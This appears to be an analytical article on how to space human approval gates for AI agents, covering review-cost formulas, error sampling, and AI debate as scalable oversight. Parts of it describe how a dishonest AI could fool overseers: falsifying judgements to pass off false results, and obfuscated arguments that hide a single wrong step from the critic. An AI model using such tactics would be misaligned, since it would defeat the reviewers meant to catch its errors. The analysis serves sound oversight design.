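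The square-root rule gives 50 steps, which is too many because the rule ignores the chance that a redone segment will fail again. But a 50-step spacing costs only 2% more than a 39-step one, and any spacing from 22 to 65 steps costs at most 10% more. A team can therefore delay a review until the agent reaches a logical stopping point without adding much to the cost. Young made a similar point about programs that can save only at the end of a stage, and described his optimum as a design goal that they wouldn't always meet exactly.

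Large errors in spacing raise the cost more, especially when the reviews are too far apart. Reviewing four times as often as is optimal adds about 60% to the cost, while reviewing a quarter as often as is optimal more than doubles it.

A team can replace the example error rate of 1% with an estimate from its own past reviews. Suppose it has a gate every ten steps and 4 of its last 20 reviews found an error. If a ten-step segment is correct 80% of the time, a single step is correct with probability 0.8^(1/10), or 97.8%. The step error rate is then about 2.2%, and the best spacing is 23 steps. With only 20 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.6%, which would put the best spacing anywhere from 54 steps down to 12. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers missed some errors.

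### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* tested these predictions by having GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. It made an error in about 4.9% of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly.

In one test, software checked each segment without error, and the researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps. The best spacings tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. Four-step segments took 1.21 attempts on average (1.22 predicted), and sixteen-step segments took 2.08 (2.23 predicted).

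The researchers also compared several ways of improving reliability, including voting among repeated answers and checking every step. Before the comparison, they used separate data to select the method that would keep failures to 10% or less with the least work. The selected method checked each four-step segment and redid any that failed. It failed on 1 of 100 new chains and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps of work per chain, exactly as forecast. Of the methods that met the reliability target, it used the least work.

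This is good evidence for the formula in a very narrow setting. The software could check a whole segment by combining its constants into a single calculation, and the researchers didn't count the computation needed to combine them. The agent could also redo any step without consequences. A person reviewing a software change has no such shortcut to the right answer, and the agent may already have done something it can't undo.

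### How reading and waiting affect the spacing

Theorem 6 gives a review the same cost however many steps it covers, but a person has to read more after a longer segment. Suppose reading adds a cost of a for every step, on top of a fixed cost of c for each review. An attempt at a segment then costs

$$k + ak + c = (1+a)\left(k + \frac{c}{1+a}\right)$$

The factor (1 + a) is the same at every spacing, so it doesn't affect which spacing is best. The formula for k* still works with c/(1 + a) in place of c.

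In the invoice example, each review takes a fixed 14 minutes: twelve of waiting, one of resuming the task and one of deciding. Each step takes half a minute, so c is 28. The developer also reads for three minutes after every ten steps, which adds 0.3 minutes per step, so a is 0.6 and c/(1 + a) is 17.5. With a 1% error rate, the best spacing is 34 steps, far more than her team's ten. The 40-step task would need only one or two reviews.

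This calculation minimises elapsed time. A team that cares only about money would leave out the wait and count the reviewer's wages. At $1 a minute, the developer's two minutes of resuming and deciding cost $2, and her reading costs 30 cents per step. If an agent step costs 5 cents, then c is 40, a is 6, and the best spacing is 21 steps.

Wider spacing is worthwhile because each review adds a wait and time to get back into the task. Without this fixed overhead, reviewing every step would be best, even when there is a lot to read, because closer reviews would add no reading and would reduce the work lost to each error.

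A reviewer who answers faster should therefore review more often. If the developer noticed every request immediately, the best spacing in the elapsed-time calculation would fall from 34 steps to about 15. The expected time per step of the finished task would also fall, from 1.7 minutes to 1.1.

The formula assumes the fixed cost is constant, but a busy reviewer's queue grows when the agent asks more often, so the best spacing is longer than the formula gives. Reading a diff also favors longer spacing when the agent often rewrites its own work, because more edits cancel out within a longer segment.

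### When reviewers miss errors

Real reviewers often approve bad work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* covers this in its Theorem 5, for an agent that has each step checked and retries it until the checker accepts. If the checker accepts a wrong step with probability $p_a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $p_r$, the odds that an accepted step is wrong are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{p_a}{1-p_r}$$

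Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of wrong steps, the early catch rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and rejects 3% of correct ones. Checking every step would reduce the error rate from 1% to only about 0.86%.

For reviews of longer segments, the effect of missed errors depends on why the reviewer misses them. If she misses them by chance, she may catch them at a later gate. Suppose she has a 50% chance of noticing each error at each gate. On average, she then catches an error at the second gate, and the agent has to redo about two segments instead of one. The overhead is c/k + 2εk, and the square-root rule gives 35 steps between reviews instead of 50, so less reliable reviewers should review more often.

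But if half of all errors are of a kind she would never notice, reviewing saves only half as much rework. The overhead that depends on spacing is then c/k + εk/2, and the best spacing rises to 71 steps. The errors she can't see still cause harm, but placing reviews closer together wouldn't prevent it.

A team could give several reviewers the same planted errors to find out whether they miss the same ones. Placing reviews closer together is likely to help only if different people miss different errors, and even then fatigue may cancel some of the benefit.

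### Correcting the work instead of redoing it

In the invoice task, the developer rejected the proposed date format, but the agent didn't have to start again. It still knew where the shop stored its dates and needed only to change its plan. If fixing an error costs a share g of the segment instead of all of it, the overhead is c/k + gεk, and the square-root rule becomes

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c}{g\,\varepsilon}}$$

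With c at 25 and ε at 1%, the best spacing rises from 50 steps to 100 if a correction saves three-quarters of the work of redoing the segment. But g can be greater than 1, because untangling a mistake that other code already depends on may take longer than redoing the segment. At g = 2, the best spacing falls to 35 steps.

A correction also gives the agent information that a simple retry would not. Theorem 6 assumes that every new attempt has a fresh chance of success, which is reasonable for arithmetic slips. But if the developer had sent the agent back without mentioning the other team's reports, it might well have proposed the same date format again. Young noticed a similar problem with computers, whose failures tended to cluster because people wrongly believed they had fixed the cause. An agent that keeps making the same mistake needs a better instruction, and more frequent reviews would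 help only by revealing that need sooner.

### Placing gates by risk

Returning to an earlier save can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. These actions need a review before they happen, whatever the regular schedule.

Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the action could do and how much unreviewed work came before it. Suppose an extra review takes 12.5 minutes, each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If the agent wants to send the email in its first step after a review, the chance of an error is 1%. The extra review is worthwhile if a mistake would do more than 12.5/(0.01 × 0.6) minutes of harm, or about 35 hours. If the email comes in the 30th step, an error in any of the 30 steps could have spoiled it, so the chance rises to 26% and the threshold falls to 80 minutes.

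The extra review can also replace the next regular one if the team restarts the count from there. Even without a restart, the added burden is modest. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data, a 1,000-step task would have about eight extra reviews on top of 26 regular ones.

Error rates also differ between parts of a task. Even in the GPT-6 Astra experiment, where every step was the same kind of calculation, they varied sharply with the numbers involved. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that if the error rate stays between two limits, the expected cost lies between the costs at those limits. For rates between 0.5% and 2%, a review every 39 steps costs between 2.0 and 3.6 per step. The best spacing would be 59 steps at 0.5% and 25 steps at 2%.

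A team that knows which parts of a task are risky can lower the total cost by placing reviews closer together there and farther apart elsewhere. Suppose a task has 300 routine steps with an error rate of 0.2%, followed by 60 difficult steps with a rate of 4%, and a review again costs as much as 25 steps. The best spacing is 100 steps in the routine part and 15 in the difficult part, which requires seven gates and has an expected cost of 753 steps. Placing a gate every 30 steps throughout would require twelve gates and raise the expected cost to 958 steps.

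A team can predict only some of the risk. It can expect that changing how a database stores its records will be riskier than reading files, but it is harder to predict when an agent will make a wrong assumption while reading those files. If the team reviews file reading less often, it could miss the mistake that starts a later problem.

### Cheap checks between human reviews

Automatic checks, such as running tests or having a second model examine a step, can catch some errors before they reach a person. Aupy and colleagues found a similar benefit in supercomputing. When a save took ten minutes and a check took 20 seconds, running several checks between saves reduced wasted time, because the program could stop soon after an error instead of running until the next save.

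*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* calculates the cost of combining the two. Let g be the average cost of getting a step past the automatic check, retries included, and q the chance that an accepted step is still wrong. With a perfect review of cost c after every k accepted steps, the total is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(kg + c)\,(1-q)^{-k}$$

In the paper's example, 5% of steps are wrong, an automatic check costs a fifth as much as a step, and a full review costs as much as two steps. Full reviews alone cost at least 1.81 per step. Automatic checks alone cost 1.63 and leave a small risk of failure. Combining one automatic check per step with a full review every 51 steps costs 1.41.

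The savings can be larger when the full review is done by a human. In the earlier case, the error rate is 1% and a review costs as much as 25 steps. If each step also goes through an automatic check that costs a tenth of a step, catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, the best spacing between human reviews rises from 39 steps to 94. The cost per finished step falls from 2.43 to 1.68, and the number of human reviews per 1,000 finished steps, including repeats, falls from about 38 to 13.

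The calculation assumes that the human reviewer catches every error that gets past the automatic check. She may miss some of the same kinds of errors as the check, as Anthropic's testers did, so the saving will probably be smaller than calculated. The team could use some of the time it saves to look more closely at what the automatic check doesn't cover.

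## When total cost grows in line with task length, faster or slower

If every review takes the same amount of labour, the best spacing between reviews doesn't depend on the length of the task, and the total cost grows linearly with that length. But a review late in a long task may take more labour than an early one, because the reviewer has more history to go back over. How fast her labour grows depends mainly on how much of that history she rereads.

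### One formula for the reviewer's labour

At each gate, the reviewer spends F minutes on resuming the task and deciding, however much the agent has done. She also spends a minutes on each new step and b minutes on each earlier step. Before gate i she has already reviewed (i − 1)k steps, so over n/k gates her labour adds up to

$$\text{Labour} = F\,\frac{n}{k} + a\,n + \frac{b\,n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - 1\right)$$

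The last term has the same form as the formula for reloaded tokens, because the reviewer and the model both reread the history from the start at every stop.

Suppose F is 3 minutes, a is 0.05 minutes, b is 0.01 minutes, and there is a gate every 20 steps. These values are illustrative, not measured. With this a, the reviewer spends three seconds on each new step, which is enough for a condensed record but not for a full log. This b could mean that she re-reads one in five earlier steps at her normal speed.

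| Task length | Gates | Fixed cost | New steps | Re-reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5 | 15 min | 5 min | 2 min | 22 min |
| 400 steps | 20 | 60 min | 20 min | 38 min | 118 min |
| 1,600 steps | 80 | 240 min | 80 min | 632 min | 952 min |

Going from 100 steps to 400 multiplies the total labour by 5.4, and going from 400 to 1,600 multiplies it by 8.1. On very long tasks, quadrupling the length would multiply it by almost 16. Beyond 820 steps, re-reading takes more labour than the other two components combined.

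Many current tasks are too short for this to be obvious. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes a benchmark of long runs by agents operating a computer, in which the median run has 121 steps and the longest has 358. With the values above, re-reading takes up about 11% of the labour at 120 steps and 30% at 360. A team that had seen only such tasks could easily conclude that its review time grows linearly and plan for 1,600 steps on that basis.

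b matters most on long tasks, and there is reason to doubt that it is zero. In the failed runs analysed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. If the same proportion held in a 1,600-step task, the gap would be over 1,000 steps, or more than 50 gates. A reviewer who reads only new steps would see the fault only at the first gate after it occurs, long before the symptom appears.

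### Changing one assumption at a time

If the reviewer never looks back further than 100 steps, re-reading on the 1,600-step task falls from 632 minutes to 77, and the total falls to 397. Every gate from the sixth onwards takes the same five minutes, so labour grows linearly. Replacing the older history with a fixed-length summary would also make growth linear. In either case, she may no longer see a decision from step 290 when its consequences appear at step 1,360.

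Widening the spacing from 20 steps to 40 throughout the task reduces the total from 952 minutes to 512, but re-reading time still grows with the square of the task's length.

If the gates instead follow the doubling schedule starting at step 20, with a final review at the end, there are only eight of them. They take about 129 minutes in total. Most of that, 80 minutes, goes to reading each step once, with another 24 minutes of fixed time and about 25 of re-reading. Re-reading now grows only linearly with task length, because the positions of all the earlier gates add up to less than twice the position of the last one.

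But an error may then go unnoticed for 640 steps, from step 640 to step 1,280. If 1% of steps introduce an error, the agent has about a 1 in 620 chance of completing those steps without one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 53%. Doubling the spacing therefore suits only very reliable agents, or work in which errors are easy to correct late.

### An intermediate case: growth with the power 1.5

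A team could also widen the spacing just enough to balance the rising cost of review against the cost of rework. At step x, a review costs F + bx minutes. If the gates near that point are k steps apart, reviewing adds (F + bx)/k minutes to each step. Let ε be the step error rate and w the cost in minutes of redoing one step. If an error means redoing the whole segment, rework adds about εwk minutes to each step. Reading new steps once costs the same at every spacing, so it can be left out. The sum is smallest at

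$$k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{F+bx}{\varepsilon w}}$$

where each step carries an overhead of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon w\,(F+bx)}$. Adding this up from the first step to the last gives

$$\text{Overhead} = \int_0^n 2\sqrt{\varepsilon w\,(F+bx)}\;dx = \frac{4\sqrt{\varepsilon w}}{3b}\left[(F+bn)^{3/2} - F^{3/2}\right]$$

Once the history is long enough for bn to be much larger than F, the overhead is close to $\tfrac{4}{3}\sqrt{\varepsilon w b}\;n^{3/2}$. The exponent is 3/2 because the number of gates grows with the square root of n and the cost of each gate grows in proportion to n. Doubling the task length therefore multiplies the overhead by about 2.8, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

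With an error rate of 0.1% and half a minute to redo a step, the best spacing widens from 77 steps at the start to 195 at step 1,600. The overhead is about 40 minutes for 400 steps, 231 minutes for 1,600 steps and 1,620 minutes for 6,400 steps. These figures are for elapsed time, not money.

Constantly adjusting the spacing gains little over keeping it fixed. For a 1,600-step task, an even spacing of 148 steps, chosen in advance, has an overhead of 237 minutes, less than 3% above the optimum. Under the same approximation, the difference stays at about 6% even on extremely long tasks. A team gets nearly all the benefit by choosing a wider spacing for a longer task and keeping to it.

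The power 1.5 holds only while the square-root rule is accurate, which requires most segments to contain no error. The exact formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* implies that as reviews become more expensive, the best spacing levels off at about 1/ε steps, because almost every longer segment would fail. Once the spacing stops growing, the overhead grows with the square of the length again. This change comes roughly when one review costs as much as all the agent's work between errors, which is around step 50,000 in the example but would be before step 5,000 at an error rate of 1%.

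### If every step must be read

The reviewer reads each step at least once under all these schedules, so her labour can't fall below *a* × *n*. Better spacing and less re-reading can only bring it closer to that linear minimum.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort in general grows in line with task length. Liang models a task as a series of decisions and divides the person's effort into specifying what they want, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Each takes a constant average amount of effort per decision, so the total grows linearly. Liang describes this derivation as essentially bookkeeping. Simulations of the same model gave growth exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real reviewers.

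Liang also claims that human effort cannot shift gradually from linear to slower growth. In the simulation with 30% of decisions new to the agent, a more capable agent reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew linearly. According to the model, effort stops growing only when all four costs per decision reach zero. Liang considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong. If an agent learned during the task, so that the share of decisions needing human input fell in proportion to 1/t at the t-th decision, the person would have to specify about five decisions in a 100-step task and only about eight in a 1,600-step one. The time spent checking the output would still grow linearly unless software could do the checking.

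The model also compares tasks of different lengths for the same agent, but in practice teams give longer tasks to more reliable agents. Liang places a gate wherever the chance of an error-free segment would otherwise drop below 80%. That is every 22 steps for an agent that gets 99% of steps right, and every 223 steps for one that gets 99.9% right. A 1,600-step task for the first agent and a 16,000-step task for the second would each need a little over 70 gates. In this calculation, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the gates ten times as far apart, although Liang writes that they become less frequent only logarithmically as agents improve. The fixed cost per task could therefore stay flat over several generations of agents, even though it grows linearly with task length for any one of them.

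### Reading a sample

A reviewer who doesn't have to read every step can do better than linear growth, provided that the faults she is looking for are common. If 5% of steps are faulty and she reads m steps at random, the chance that she finds at least one faulty step is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

She needs to read 59 steps for a 95% chance, whether the task has 400 steps or 16,000. At three seconds each, that takes about three minutes, compared with 80 minutes to read every step of a 1,600-step task once.

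A sample of 59 steps is enough to decide whether to accept or reject the work as a whole, but not to repair it. In the 1,600-step task, 80 steps would be faulty, and the sample would contain about three of them. Each sampled step may also take her longer than three seconds to read, since she has to work out what the agent was doing at that point.

Sampling is much less useful for finding a single bad step. If she reads a fraction f of the steps, she finds it with probability f. Reading those 59 steps would give her a 3.7% chance of finding it in a 1,600-step task, and she would have to read 1,520 steps for a 95% chance. If she recognises a bad step only half the time, her chance is f/2, which is 50% even if she reads every step. A wrong decision about how to store dates may appear in only one of hundreds of steps and still spoil the whole change.

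Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove a formal version of this distinction in *How to Avoid Debate*. They consider an untrusted AI system carrying out a computation that depends on many human judgements. If the result would stay the same with up to 5% of the judgements wrong, the system can pass off a false result only by falsifying more than 5% of them, so a modest number of random checks will probably expose it. The number of checks needed depends on that percentage, not on the length of the computation. If the result depends on every judgement, a person must check them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single AI system can avoid this in general.

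Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can sometimes make a result more robust, but it uses up some of the time that sampling saves. Long chains of dependent judgements are also a problem in one version of the protocol, because the number of checks rises with the number of layers in the chain, and an agent's task can have hundreds. Another version avoids this, but protects only against cheating systems with limited computing power. Sampling therefore suits a survey of 200 papers, where a few misread papers rarely change the conclusion, much better than it suits a change to a database.

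### Debate between AI systems

A reviewer wouldn't need to sample steps at random if she had a reliable way to find the bad one. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which is right. For a 1,600-step task, the defender would present the full record, and the critic would read all of it and name one step as wrong. The reviewer, acting as judge, would check only that step. The critic can win by naming a real error, but if the record has none, she will find nothing wrong with whatever step it names.

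*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that such a protocol needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is. The honest system needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In another version, the defender states what the situation was halfway through and the critic chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, which takes 11 rounds for 1,600 steps.

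These versions assume that the same question always gets the same human answer. To allow for disagreement between people, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model each judgement as a probability. For example, the defender might claim that three-quarters of people would see a serious flaw in a study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a group of people whether they see one and compares the share who do with the defender's figure. The number of judgements is proportional to K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers can change the final result.

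K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves nothing. If K stays fixed as tasks get longer, the number of judgements also stays fixed, but it may still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, though constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of information a judge has to look at. For a computation with s elementary operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The log₂(s) bits give the address where the critic claims an error, and the other three are the disputed output and its two inputs. The judge needs about 14 bits for a computation of 1,600 operations and about 17 for one of 16,000. A step in an agent's log contains far more than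 one bit, so these numbers can't be converted into minutes. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### What debate assumes

Debate reduces a reviewer's labour in this way only if the agent produces a record that a patient person could check in full, the critic can find the error, and the judge is right about the single step in dispute. The last condition is doubtful, because people often approve bad work even when they have little to read.

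The last assumption fails in the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a defender that splits a question into many smaller ones and answers exactly one wrongly, so that neither system can feasibly work out which. The critic may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the error. The proposed remedy works only for problems that can be divided so that small errors in the parts don't change the overall answer.

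Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, make this condition precise. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a question support it, and the defender says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. A critic who picks at random among the papers said to support the claim will then find a misreported one with probability (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. Eleven picks would expose the lie about 96% of the time. But if the defender says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the answer, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under their protocol, the critic wins just by showing that the argument is this fragile.

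The chance of 1/4 corresponds to a sensitivity ρ of 4. If every claim divides into further claims through d levels, the search takes about $\rho^d$ queries about human judgement. With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the search takes only about 64 queries. As levels are added, the number of queries grows roughly as the number of bottom-level claims to the power 0.3, so doubling the claims adds only about 23% more queries. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Much of this search might take no human time, because the critic could predict what people would say, but the saving depends on how accurate those predictions are.

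Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, properly motivated to oppose each other, with one of them telling the truth. This is a serious concern if both systems come from the same developer and share the same blind spots. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras intended human judgement mainly for training. Once the models are in use, people would accept the defender's output unless the critic objected, so a team using debate this way at an approval gate would depend on the critic to catch errors.

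### Experiments on debate

The experiments test whether debate helps judges reach the right answer, not how much reading it saves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

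This is encouraging, but guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so much of the gain came from correcting those beliefs. After the debate, judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, which makes them far less reliable than the judge in the proofs. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did raise accuracy to 65.3%.

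Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would reduce labour further, but results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability. Success in all four games declined as the supervised system became stronger.

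In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so every judge read about the same amount. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a judge could handle a 1,600-step task as quickly as a 100-step one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

### Growth rates and the data behind them

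The table shows how the reviewer's labour grows under each assumption once tasks are long. The row on re-optimised spacing instead shows the overhead of reviewing and rework.

| Assumption | Growth | Effect of doubling the task | Data behind the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing, all earlier history re-read | n² | 4 times | Indirect: symptoms often appear long after the fault |
| Spacing re-optimised as history grows | n^1.5, until spacing reaches its limit | 2.8 times | None for the rising review cost |
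| Even spacing, no re-reading or a capped amount | n | 2 times | None on how far back reviewers look |
| Doubling spacing, every step read | n | 2 times | None on whether agents are reliable enough |
| Fixed chance of finding one bad step by sampling | n | 2 times | Follows from probability |
| Debate over nested claims, ρ = 4, 99 parts each | n^0.3 | 1.2 times | Proof only |
| Sampling for common faults | constant | no change | Follows from probability, if faults are common |
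| Debate with a capable critic and a reliable judge | constant | no change | Proof; experiments cast doubt on the judge |

These rates cover only labour. They exclude any loss of accuracy as approvals accumulate and the time spent waiting for approval, which can rise faster than labour if the reviewer has a queue.

The laboratory timings of resumption lag and the tests of the spacing formula on GPT-6 Astra partly support some of the inputs. The main gap is b, the time spent on earlier history, because it determines whether growth is linear or quadratic.

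The studies that come closest to measuring how approval cost grows with task length compare interfaces, and none was designed to vary length while keeping the kind of task the same. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about recorded runs in two interfaces. The new one saved them an average of 59 seconds on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about its output. In *Atlas* (2026), 14 people reviewed research runs that had taken the agent 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 items, such as retrieved papers. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recorded whether people checked an agent's output, its workflow or both, and how often they judged the result correctly.

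Measured time could also be misleading if reviewers respond to a growing history by skipping it. Their time per gate would stay flat and total labour would look linear, while more old errors got through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on overreliance in which people engaged more in checking an AI system's work when checking took less effort. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant said it was hard to go back to a run after not checking it immediately.

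A team could estimate b by timing the first and twentieth gates of the same tasks, and could plant an old error in some of them to see whether reviewers catch it. With the illustrative values, the first gate takes 4 minutes and the twentieth takes 7.8. If both take 4 minutes and reviewers still catch the old errors, re-reading isn't a problem at that length. If reviewers are just as quick but miss the errors, the team has kept labour linear by giving up some protection.

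## Steps, human hours or elapsed time as the measure of task length

The growth rates so far are for task length measured in agent steps. They might differ if a team measured length in human-equivalent hours or elapsed time instead. For example, approval labour that grows with the square of the number of steps might grow only in proportion to the hours a skilled person would need for the task.

### Measuring the invoice task three ways

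The invoice task took 40 agent steps and 88 minutes of elapsed time. Suppose a developer without an agent would have needed two hours.

Steps are the easiest to measure, because the harness can count its calls to the model. But the count depends on how much the agent does in each step. An agent that searches five files one at a time takes five steps, while one that writes a script to search all five may take only one.

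Elapsed time needs only a clock, but it includes the wait for approval. The agent ran for 20 of the 88 minutes. If the developer had noticed every request immediately, the task would have taken 40 minutes. Because elapsed time depends partly on the approval process, a team that wants to predict the cost of approval should start from the agent's running time instead.

Human-equivalent hours are the hardest to measure. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, then took the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) relied on experts' own reports of how long their tasks take, and other experts checked those reports.

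A task's length in human hours also depends on who does it. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in their usual job, because its contractors, like new hires or freelancers, know little about the project beforehand. A developer who had maintained the invoice code for years might need 40 minutes instead of two hours.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure based on human time is the *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR runs an agent on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

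$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the agent would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

The agent's running time doesn't appear in this formula. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, for example, and have less to look up. A team therefore can't use the horizon to predict how long the agent would run or how many times it would stop for approval.

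Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the Mythos result in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that it has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be six hours or 24.

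Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A team that spaced its reviews by human hours alone would review all three groups equally often.

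METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A reviewer approving the solutions has no reason to go back to the first problem when she checks the 500th, so her labour grows linearly with the number of problems. But in a long debugging task, where each fix depends on what the agent has already tried, she may have to reread earlier work.

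### Calls and minutes on the same tasks

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a data analysis or reproducing an experiment, with a limit of three hours per run. The time a skilled person would need for a task is the same whichever model attempts it, but the average numbers of calls and minutes per task differed between models.

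| Model | Model calls | Minutes of model time | Gates, one every 10 calls | Gates, one per hour of model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 79 | 103 | about 8 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 200 | 112 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 83 | about 21 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 453 | 84 | about 45 | 1 |

If the team switched from Hunyuan hy4 to MiniMax M3 and kept a gate every ten calls, its reviewers would get almost six times as many approval requests. If the gate came after each hour of model time instead, the switch would not change the number of requests.

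Model time, which excludes the time an agent spends running commands, made up between 48% and 76% of each run. An approval gate after every hour of elapsed time would come two or three times in a run that used the full three hours. Hunyuan hy4 averaged 141 seconds per step, so its 79 calls took up nearly the whole three-hour limit.

Some of the extra calls were probably wasted. Only 16.8% of runs passed, and a stuck agent can make hundreds of calls without making progress. In successful runs, the median was 58 steps for Hunyuan hy4 and 218 for MiniMax M3, but the two models didn't solve the same tasks. Still, the difference is large enough that one model's step is clearly a poor substitute for another's. When two models attempted the same task, they shared only 3% of their exact commands on average.

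Comparing task lengths across benchmarks by counting steps is risky. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.4 steps on its computer tasks, compared with 45.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MyPCBench, an earlier benchmark. The paper argues that its tasks must be longer, because the stronger model, Opus 4.7, should otherwise need fewer steps. That is probably right, but the sevenfold difference in steps doesn't show that the tasks are seven times as long.

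*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of the opposite problem, in which step counts are similar but times differ. Two agents set up a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long, because at every step it generated several possible actions and had another model choose between them.

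The ratio of running time to human time varies even more. In OSWorld-Human, an agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, at least 24 times longer than the less than 30 seconds a person would need. In GDPval, GPT-5 produced work about 90 times faster than the experts' reported times, before anyone checked its quality. No single conversion factor could cover both cases. The jobs and systems are very different, though, and *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate computers, notes reports that several newer models exceed human accuracy on a revised version of the OSWorld tasks.

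### Why elapsed time changes when the work does not

Anthropic warns against comparing METR's hours with the length of turns in Claude Code. METR's hours measure how long tasks take humans, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. METR's tasks also have no interruptions or real consequences, whereas the turns come from real use. The median turn of around 45 seconds hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic cites about 42 minutes at that percentile alongside METR's nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but the gap does not mean that users allow the model only a seventh of the autonomy it could handle.

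A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question or the user interrupts, and one task can include many turns. Turn duration is therefore closer to the time between approval gates than to task length. The number of steps in a given time also depends heavily on the model. At the step times in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 45 minutes would be about 19 steps for Hunyuan hy4 and 117 for MiniMax M3.

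Anthropic's and METR's figures have both risen, which the AI newsletter Latent Space calls a "directionally similar story". But they could easily move in opposite directions, because making a model faster shortens its turns without changing its time horizon. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular service. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra and an updated harness together complete the tasks in Mind2Web, a web-use benchmark, 1.9 times faster than its previous model and harness.

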